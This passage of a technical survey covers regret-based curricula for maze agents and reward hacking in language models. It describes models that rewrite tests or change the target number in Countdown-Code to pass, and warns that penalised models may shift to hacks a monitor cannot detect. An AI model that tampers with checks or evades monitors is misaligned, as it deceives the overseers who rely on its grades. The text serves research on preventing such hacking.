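A simpler approach would be to train on the levels where the agent earns least. The table shows the drawback for a mouse that always runs to the corner. In this example, the cheese is 20 moves away if the mouse can reach it, and each move multiplies the reward by 0.999.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
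| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse's return is equally low in a maze that could correct it and in a maze that nobody can solve. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, where they introduced regret as a way to generate training levels. They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that successes and failures differ clearly enough in reward.

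Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried selecting training levels by low return. For most training mixtures, unsolvable mazes came to fill about 80% of the store of training levels, though they make up only about 18% of the mazes from the ordinary generator. The resulting policies did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner, probably because the mouse hardly ever earned a reward to learn from.

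Minimax regret closely resembles the excess-loss version of group DRO, with levels in place of groups. Subtracting the best achievable result makes no difference on Waterbirds, but it matters a lot in mazes, because an unsolvable maze is like a group whose labels no model can predict. Regret-based training requires an estimate of the best possible return in each level, but no group labels.

### Domain randomisation, level replay and ACCEL

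Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training levels. One of them, domain randomisation, trains on every batch it draws from a fixed mixture of levels, so it maximises average return and is the counterpart of ERM.

Prioritised level replay keeps a buffer, a store of high-regret levels. Their version alternates at random between two operations:

1. Draw new levels from the fixed mixture, run the current policy on them without training, estimate its regret, and keep the levels with the highest estimates.
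2. Draw levels from the buffer, train on them, and update their regret estimates.

The buffer held 4,096 levels. Replay favours the levels ranked highest by estimated regret. A common rule, which *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses, makes a level's replay probability proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, the top level is ten times as likely as the tenth, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates training further. Levels that haven't been replayed for a long time get some extra probability.

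Training only on replayed levels discards a lot of experience, but there is a theoretical reason for it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, analyse training that uses replayed levels with probability $p$ and random ones otherwise. At equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the choice of levels can improve against the other, worst-case regret is within

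$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

of the best possible, where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest returns. For returns between 0 and 1, this is 1 at $p = 0.5$, which guarantees nothing, and 0.2 at $p = 0.9$. Without updates on random levels, it is zero. However, nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium.

ACCEL adds a third operation, which makes small changes to the levels the agent has just trained on and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret, so editing one high-regret level can produce many more. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made each new version by applying 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. These edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce diverging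 mazes only from mazes that already diverged.

All three methods trained on the same number of game steps. The regret-based methods took about twice as long because they also ran the policy on levels just to score them.

### Two regret estimates

To estimate regret, a program needs the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate substitutes the highest return that the agent has ever achieved there:

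$$\hat G(\pi;\theta) = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\hat V_{\text{latest}}$ is the current policy's average return in its latest attempts. Suppose that the cheese is 20 moves away and the mouse finds it in one attempt out of ten. The estimate is about $0.98 - 0.10 = 0.88$, which is correct. If the mouse never finds the cheese, both terms are zero and so is the estimate, although the true regret is 0.98. The maze then gets the same score as an unsolvable one. The problem is the same as with weights on zero-advantage episodes, since the agent has to succeed once before the method can help.

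The exact estimate replaces $\hat V_{\max}$ with the true maximum. In the cheese mazes, a program finds the length $d$ of the shortest path and computes the discounted reward $\gamma^{d-1}$. In the game with keys and chests, it compares 21,600 possible collection orders. Such calculations are possible only in simple games, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues present the exact estimate as a stand-in for better future estimates.

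### Results in three maze games

The games used 13-by-13 mazes with random walls. The share of diverging levels in the underlying mixture ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The main tests used levels from the diverging generator, and further tests used ordinary levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Diverging share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
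| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, domain randomisation produced agents that still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in diverging ones, so they failed because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. In the keys-and-chests game, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and diverging levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

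By the paper's settings, a run in the corner game used about 1.6 million mazes. With a 1% share of diverging levels, roughly 16,000 of those mazes had the cheese away from the corner, yet under ordinary training the mouse still learned to run to the corner. The diverging levels probably made up too little of the average return to prevent this. It is unlikely that the mouse had memorised so many exceptions.

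At the same share of 1%, every regret-based method succeeded in the corner game, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the generator would have supplied only about 16 diverging mazes in the whole corner run, and ACCEL's edits multiplied them. Level replay with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. The theorem would require policies to be optimal everywhere, but maps of performance by cheese position showed blind spots in some regret-trained agents.

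The necessary share depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the dish to one layer, even domain randomisation became fairly robust at small shares. More layers made domain randomisation much more likely to learn the proxy but made little difference to the regret-based methods. The thresholds of 1% and 10% are therefore specific to these games.

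Longer training only partly made up for a small share of diverging episodes. In the dish game, domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left it less robust than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

An agent corrected late may also keep some of its preference for the proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then retrained them to reach another. When the agents then chose between pairs of objects, their preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second goal did not share. If the two goals did share a feature, the agents valued the new goal's other feature much less than usual. These results suggest that diverging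 episodes are more useful before the agent has learned the proxy, although the experiments did not use regret or rare levels.

### Where regret-based training failed

In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate of regret, but it did well with exact regret, so the estimate was at fault. Diverging levels have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. The highest return on record is then too low, and the estimate understates regret in the levels that matter. This appears to have harmed ACCEL's results more than replay's because ACCEL's edits multiplied the levels with the highest estimates, even when those estimates were wrong.

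Replay also can't amplify a rare level until that level appears. As the share of diverging levels fell, the regret-based methods selected a smaller proportion of diverging levels. Each method's protection eventually failed, except that of ACCEL with exact regret, which worked at every positive share. When the mixture contained no diverging levels, neither replay nor the main version of ACCEL had any to amplify.

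To see what edits can add, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions of ACCEL:

- The main version never changed whether a level diverged. It could copy diverging levels freely once it had one.
- A second version ended every set of edits by redrawing the position of the cheese, or the numbers of keys and chests, in the original proportions. At a diverging share of 1%, 99% of edited levels were therefore non-diverging, even if they came from a diverging one.
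- A mixed version left the type of level alone in about 35% of cases and redrew it in the rest.
- An unrestricted version redrew it without regard to the original proportions, for example by moving the cheese to a random place.

The main version beat the mixed one, which beat the version that always redrew levels in the original proportions, so the ability to copy rare levels mattered. Only the unrestricted version filled its buffer with diverging levels when the mixture contained none, and it did so with both regret estimates. The designer had to allow for the cheese being outside the corner, but did not have to know that the mouse would prefer the corner.

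In another experiment, the diverging mazes in training had the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while in the test mazes it could be anywhere. Regret-based methods still amplified the diverging mazes, and this partial variety was sometimes enough for them to prevent misgeneralisation. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of square.

### Better regret estimates

The usual estimates of regret are also weak outside goal misgeneralisation. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two of them on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's predicted return from the highest return it has achieved on the level, and positive value loss measures how much better the agent does than predicted. Neither reliably picked out the levels that the agent could solve only some of the time, and both often favoured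 levels it had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in settings where it was available.

Their alternative is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. It did better than the regret estimates in their tests, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts it because exact regret is out of reach in complex games. Learnability could easily overlook diverging levels, however. Compare an ordinary level that the agent solves 90% of the time with a diverging one that it solves 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success:

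| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Diverging | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The diverging level ranks far above other levels by regret but far below them by learnability. Learnability is higher on levels where the agent can make progress now, and an agent committed to a proxy makes almost no progress on diverging levels.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look for opportunities that the agent missed during an episode. If $V(s_t)$ is the return that the current policy expects from its position at step $t$, then in a game without chance events

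$$\text{regret} \ge \max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big] - V(s_0).$$

An optimal policy could have reached the same position and done at least as well from there. For example, if the mouse's expected return is 0.1 at the start but 0.8 beside the cheese, its regret is at least about 0.7. In practice, a network predicts these values and may overestimate them, so the method sets the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved.

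This estimate improved both level replay and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. It helped more in mazes with a key and a locked door, where only a small fraction of random levels require the key. Replay did very poorly there with either older estimate, and learnability did poorly too. In larger mazes, replay did worse than a trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it, though training with the generator took about four times as long. Like diverging levels, levels that require a key are rare and informative, but they test a skill rather than a goal.

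The new estimate may add little for a mouse that always heads for the corner. Such a mouse would walk past the cheese, so an accurate prediction of its return beside the cheese is close to zero. If the network had instead learned to predict a high return at the corner, as the CoinRun critic did at the end wall, the score might be high when the mouse arrives there and earns nothing. But the score would still be zero if the mouse had never solved the maze.

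Yuan and colleagues score each new level without estimating regret. They make a trial update to the policy on the level, then divide the squared size of the parameter change by the step size. To a first approximation, this score equals the improvement from the update. On unfamiliar test mazes, the middle half of the method's results averaged 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the strongest alternative. This method too should give a low score to a level where every attempt fails, because the policy can learn little from it.

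A second agent could supply the missing information if it succeeds where the first one fails. Dennis and colleagues used this approach in their original method, PAIRED. A generator creates levels, two agents play them, and the difference between the agents' returns is the estimate of regret. The generator and the stronger agent both gain from a larger difference, so they could collude to inflate the estimate instead of producing a fair test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes PAIRED among its cases of unintended solutions for this reason. Jiang and colleagues found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

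Another option is to train a fresh agent to near-perfection on every level. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is accurate but takes so much computation that a designer can evaluate only a few settings. The paper instead trains a classifier to predict which settings are solvable. Such a classifier could distinguish a solvable diverging maze that the mouse has never solved from an unsolvable one, which the agent's own returns cannot do.

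### Beyond maze games

There appears to be no published replication of these results outside grid mazes, although level replay itself also works in other environments. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) tested the original method on all 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun, but measured general performance rather than the pursuit of proxies.

Regret may also be less informative in harder tasks. In the mazes, the agents had mastered navigation, so most of the remaining regret came from pursuing the wrong goal. In a set of programming tasks that are all solvable and earn a reward of 0 or 1, regret is the failure rate. A regret-based method would then spend much of its training on tasks that are merely difficult, which is also the drawback of grouping prompts by difficulty. This could still help if the diverging tasks get a larger share of training than before, but the gain would probably be smaller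 than in the mazes.

### Correct rewards in the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in diverging levels. This assumption matters more for regret-based training than for ordinary training, because regret-based training searches for rare levels and trains on them heavily. If a programming error rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner in one maze out of 100,000, the error would hardly matter under ordinary training. Under regret-based training, a mouse that looks for the cheese would have high regret in that maze, so the maze would enter the buffer as soon as the mouse stumbled on the reward. ACCEL would then produce more mazes like it.

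The minimax theorem still holds in this case, but it applies to the reward as the designer wrote it, including its errors. The ideal policy under that reward goes to the cheese where the program rewards cheese and to the corner where the program rewards the corner. A reward-seeking agent that always predicts the grader correctly behaves the same way, so it has zero regret in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable systems should be better at finding rare, high-regret levels, which would make the method stronger as AI improves. By the same reasoning, those systems should also be better at finding levels where the grader is wrong.

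They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty. As a step in this direction, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes applying minimax regret to uncertainty about how closely the written reward tracks the true one, perhaps with level replay for training, but leaves the experiment to future work.

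## Reward hacking in language models: regrading and weighting the revealing episodes

A language model hacks its reward when it earns a high grade without doing what the task was meant to achieve, such as by editing the tests that check its code. Such an episode reveals that the model is missing the intended outcome, but giving it more weight makes the problem worse unless someone corrects the grade first. In one small test environment, lowering the reward for detected hacks made them rare while the model kept improving at the real task. Reward models, which grade answers in place of people, also learn to rely on spurious attributes. Reweighting their training data has reduced their bias toward long answers, but somewhat worsened their performance in other respects.

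### Why the grade comes first

Suppose a coding model makes eight attempts at one problem, and the grader checks only whether the tests pass at the end. The table shows the advantage of each attempt (its reward minus the average).

| Attempt | Number | Advantage, faulty grade | Advantage, corrected grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 2 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Edits the tests | 2 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
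| Fails | 4 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

With a weight of 10 on this problem, the advantage of editing the tests becomes +5 under the faulty grade and −2.5 under the corrected grade.

In the maze games, whether a level diverged did not depend on what the mouse did. Here the grade is wrong only for attempts that tamper, so a designer has to inspect the attempts, not just the problems, to find the misgraded episodes. Giving the tampering attempts a weight of zero would stop training from reinforcing them but would not discourage them.

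### Measuring hacks in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where both the faulty and the correct grade are easy to compute. The model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of a few given numbers exactly once. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test.

The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes on the files as the model left them. The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct for the original numbers and target. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57, which can be reached with 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model changed the target to 175, which it could reach, and another rewrote the test to accept any answer.

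Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues trained the models on the 15,599 sample solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test, a filter developers commonly use. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which the filter missed because they also passed. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then made this rare behaviour dominant in some models, even though nobody had given the hacks extra weight. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the problems when it always gave its most likely output, and 85% when it sampled more freely. Only two of eight models learned to hack without the sample solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to hack even with them.

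### Penalties and their alternatives

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was a penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 for hacks:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the proxy and true rewards are both } 1,\\ 1-p & \text{if the proxy reward is } 1 \text{ and the true reward is } 0,\\ 0 & \text{if the proxy reward is } 0.\end{cases}$$

Another remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training and removes that text afterwards. The model hacked almost every problem in training but hardly any once the text was gone. Every remedy brought hacking below 20%, but they differed greatly in how well the model solved the problems.

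| Remedy | What it requires | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | knowing the loophole | fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | knowing the loophole | about 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | knowing the loophole | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | detecting tampering in every attempt | recovered and kept rising |
| Removing hacks from the sample solutions | an exact check of each sample, once | about 78% |

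Training directly on the true reward would require an exact check of every attempt. The penalty only requires detecting hacks, and comparing the files before and after each attempt is enough for that, because every hack in this environment involves editing something other than the answer.

The penalty also reduced hacking on other programming tasks, where models typically hacked in a different way, by writing code that returned the expected outputs of the visible tests instead of computing them. As the penalty rose, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, and from 14% to 3% on a harder set. The HumanEval rate was only 3% before any of this training, so the penalty offset only part of the increase. Another language model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

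### The penalty as a weight

If every correct solution passes the test, the penalised reward is a weighted average of the two grades:

$$R = (1-p)\,R_{\text{proxy}} + p\,R_{\text{true}}.$$

A penalty of $p = 0.75$ therefore gives, on average, the same rewards as grading a random three quarters of the attempts correctly and the rest with the faulty test, so $p$ is in effect the weight of the correct grade.

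Unlike an episode weight, however, the penalty can change the direction of an update. Let $s$, $h$ and $f$ be the shares of attempts at a problem that solve it, hack it and fail. The advantage of a hack is

$$(1-p) - \big[s + (1-p)h\big] = (1-p)(s+f) - s,$$

which is negative only if

$$p > \frac{f}{s+f}.$$

To discourage hacking on a problem, the penalty must exceed the model's failure rate on legitimate attempts. At $p = 0.25$, the model must therefore solve the problem in more than 75% of those attempts. If it never solves the problem, hacking still earns more reward than failing under any penalty below 1. This may explain why larger penalties worked better. It is also consistent with even the smallest penalty working, since a model trained without hacks in its samples eventually solved about 78% of the problems.

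The normalisation in GRPO, the training method used here, creates a second difference. Suppose two attempts out of eight solve the problem, four hack it and two fail. Each hack then has a normalised advantage of +0.33 at a penalty of $p = 0.25$, zero at $p = 0.5$ and −0.33 at $p = 0.75$. But if four attempts hack and four fail, each hack has an advantage of +1 at every penalty below 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. If all eight hack, every advantage is zero. A penalty introduced after hacking has become dominant may therefore have little effect, whereas Khalifa and colleagues applied theirs while hacking was still rare.

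### Hacks that the detector misses

If the detector catches only a fraction $d$ of hacks, the average reward for a hack is $1 - dp$, and the condition becomes $dp > f/(s+f)$. If $p = 0.75$ and the detector catches half of the hacks, the penalty works only on problems where fewer than 37.5% of legitimate attempts fail.

The misses are unlikely to be random. A kind of hack that the detector never catches keeps its full reward, so training can shift the model from detectable hacks to undetectable ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor could lead to such evasion. Comparing files detects only tampering. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical conversation task that partly rewards the model for telling users what they want to hear, which comparing files would not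 detect.

A reward-seeking agent could respond to a penalty by hacking only where it expects to escape detection. The results on other programming tasks are some evidence that the penalty did more than teach the model to avoid detection, because the file comparison would not have caught the hacks there. But the penalty may have weakened a habit of cheating without making the model try to write correct programs.

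### Robustness over reward functions

When nobody can tell which grades are wrong, a designer can optimise for many possible true rewards at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The agent maximises its return under the worst reward function with this correlation.

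To see what the worst case looks like, rescale all rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every permitted reward then has the form

$$R = r\,R_{\text{proxy}} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and otherwise free. The worst $U$ penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy for reasons that the proxy does not explain. This gives the objective

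$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and it grows fastest for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the true reward is in the set and the policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, the true improvement is at least as large as this objective.

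For a coding example, suppose the reference model solves 10% of problems, hacks 1% and fails the rest. One new policy solves 50% and hacks 1%, while another solves 10% and hacks 41%. Both pass the tests 51% of the time, so the proxy scores them equally. With $r = 0.4$, the objective is 0.16 for the first and −2.98 for the second. But it favours the first only because the reference model solved problems more often than it hacked them. If the reference model had hacked 10% and solved 1%, the objective would favour hacking, giving 0.16 to a policy that hacked 50% and solved 1%, and −2.98 to one that hacked 10% and solved 41%.

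Group DRO also trains against a worst case, but over a different set.

| | Group DRO | Robust optimisation over rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What varies in the worst case | the mixture of groups | the reward function |
| What training takes as correct | the label of each example | the correlation under the reference policy |
| What the designer supplies | group labels | a reference policy and $r$ |

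Robust optimisation over rewards accounts for the possibility that some grades are wrong, which group DRO does not, but it cannot learn the correct grades. It makes the agent cautious about unfamiliar behaviour, including rare correct solutions it should learn.

The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. In the language model experiment, a small language model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one supplied the true reward. The method had better worst-case returns than an earlier approach that penalises distance from the reference policy, and its true reward remained competitive. The right value of $r$ is unknown in practice, and the values chosen for the five tasks ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. A variant that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features did better in the worst case over such rewards,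 but its performance fell when the true reward used other features.

### Length bias in reward models

A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs in which a person or another model marked one answer as better. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. This correlation is far weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds, but reward models amplify it.

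RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures the effect of style by varying the styles of paired correct and incorrect answers. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in the Easy split and incorrect in the Hard split, while both answers have the same style in the Normal split. The Hard split therefore corresponds to the minority group.

Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 training pairs to shift a reward model's accuracy from the Easy split to the Hard split. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies with a low loss on a training pair also tended to have a low loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard. They computed the smallest changes to the pairs' weights expected to produce the desired shift, then trained a new model with the new weights. One version set targets for the three splits, and another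 set separate targets for five subject areas within each split.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Simply down-weighting pairs with longer preferred answers overcorrected the length bias. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard but fell to 46.3% on Easy, so the model did worse when the correct answer was longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also points out that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so removing the whole correlation between length and preference may be a mistake. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with an explicit length penalty.

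The three-target version came close to regrading good data, because about 5% of its weights were negative and Wang and colleagues implemented these by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Many of the affected pairs contrasted a full, helpful answer with a short refusal. In the Easy split, accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Resetting the weights of 2,112 helpful-versus-refusal pairs to 1 removed about two thirds of the damage and kept the gain on Hard. A short answer can be worse for reasons unrelated to its length, and a method that counts such a pair as evidence of length bias will train the model incorrectly.

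The method took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but the weights could be reused. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family, 13.6 points in a larger one, and only 2.8 points in a model from another family. The targets came from RM-Bench, which was also used to measure the gains, so the gains look somewhat better than they would on an unrelated test.

### Adding ties

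A designer can also add new pairs in which only the spurious attribute differs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, to the data for direct preference optimisation. Each answer in a tie is as likely to carry the "preferred" mark as the other, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{m}),$$

where the margin $m$ measures how strongly the model favours one answer. The slope of this loss is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. It is zero if the model is already indifferent, 0.05 at $m = 0.2$ and 0.48 at $m = 4$. Ties with large margins are therefore the most useful, and finding them takes only a run of the model on each candidate.

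In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined which hotel was better, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, were associated with the better hotel in training and the worse one in testing. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model chose correctly in 74.6% of test cases. With the 500 ties that had the largest margins, it reached 92.1%. In a second task, where the spurious attribute was the number of emojis, the accuracies were 59.3% and 68.4%.

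Ties avoid wrong grades only if the two answers are equally good. Moya and colleagues could ensure this for hotels by swapping details that did not affect quality. Lengthening an ordinary answer without making it better or worse is much harder.

### Bias that moves to another attribute

As with classifiers, suppressing one spurious attribute can increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to each answer's length from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

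Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. Training against a reward model changes which answers the language model writes, and the new bias may appear only in the changed answers. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. Wang and colleagues likewise tested their reward models on benchmark pairs, not by training a language model against them.

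### Varying the share of revealing episodes

The most direct test of reweighting would train a language model with reinforcement learning, vary the share or weight of correctly graded diverging episodes, and measure what the model pursues. No experiment in this section does exactly that. Moya and colleagues come close by varying the number of ties, but their models learned from fixed pairs and made single choices.

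Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks among 2,000 sample solutions. During later reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% when hacks made up 5% of the samples, and at roughly 45% to 52% when they made up 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% in all three cases, but took longer when there were fewer hacks. A small share of bad examples can therefore lead to frequent hacking, but the results don't show how many good examples would offset them.

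A designer could run the missing experiment in Countdown-Code by grading a share of the problems against the original test, leaving the loophole open in the rest, and varying that share or its weight. The model must not be able to tell the two kinds of problem apart, or it could earn full reward by hacking only where the loophole works.
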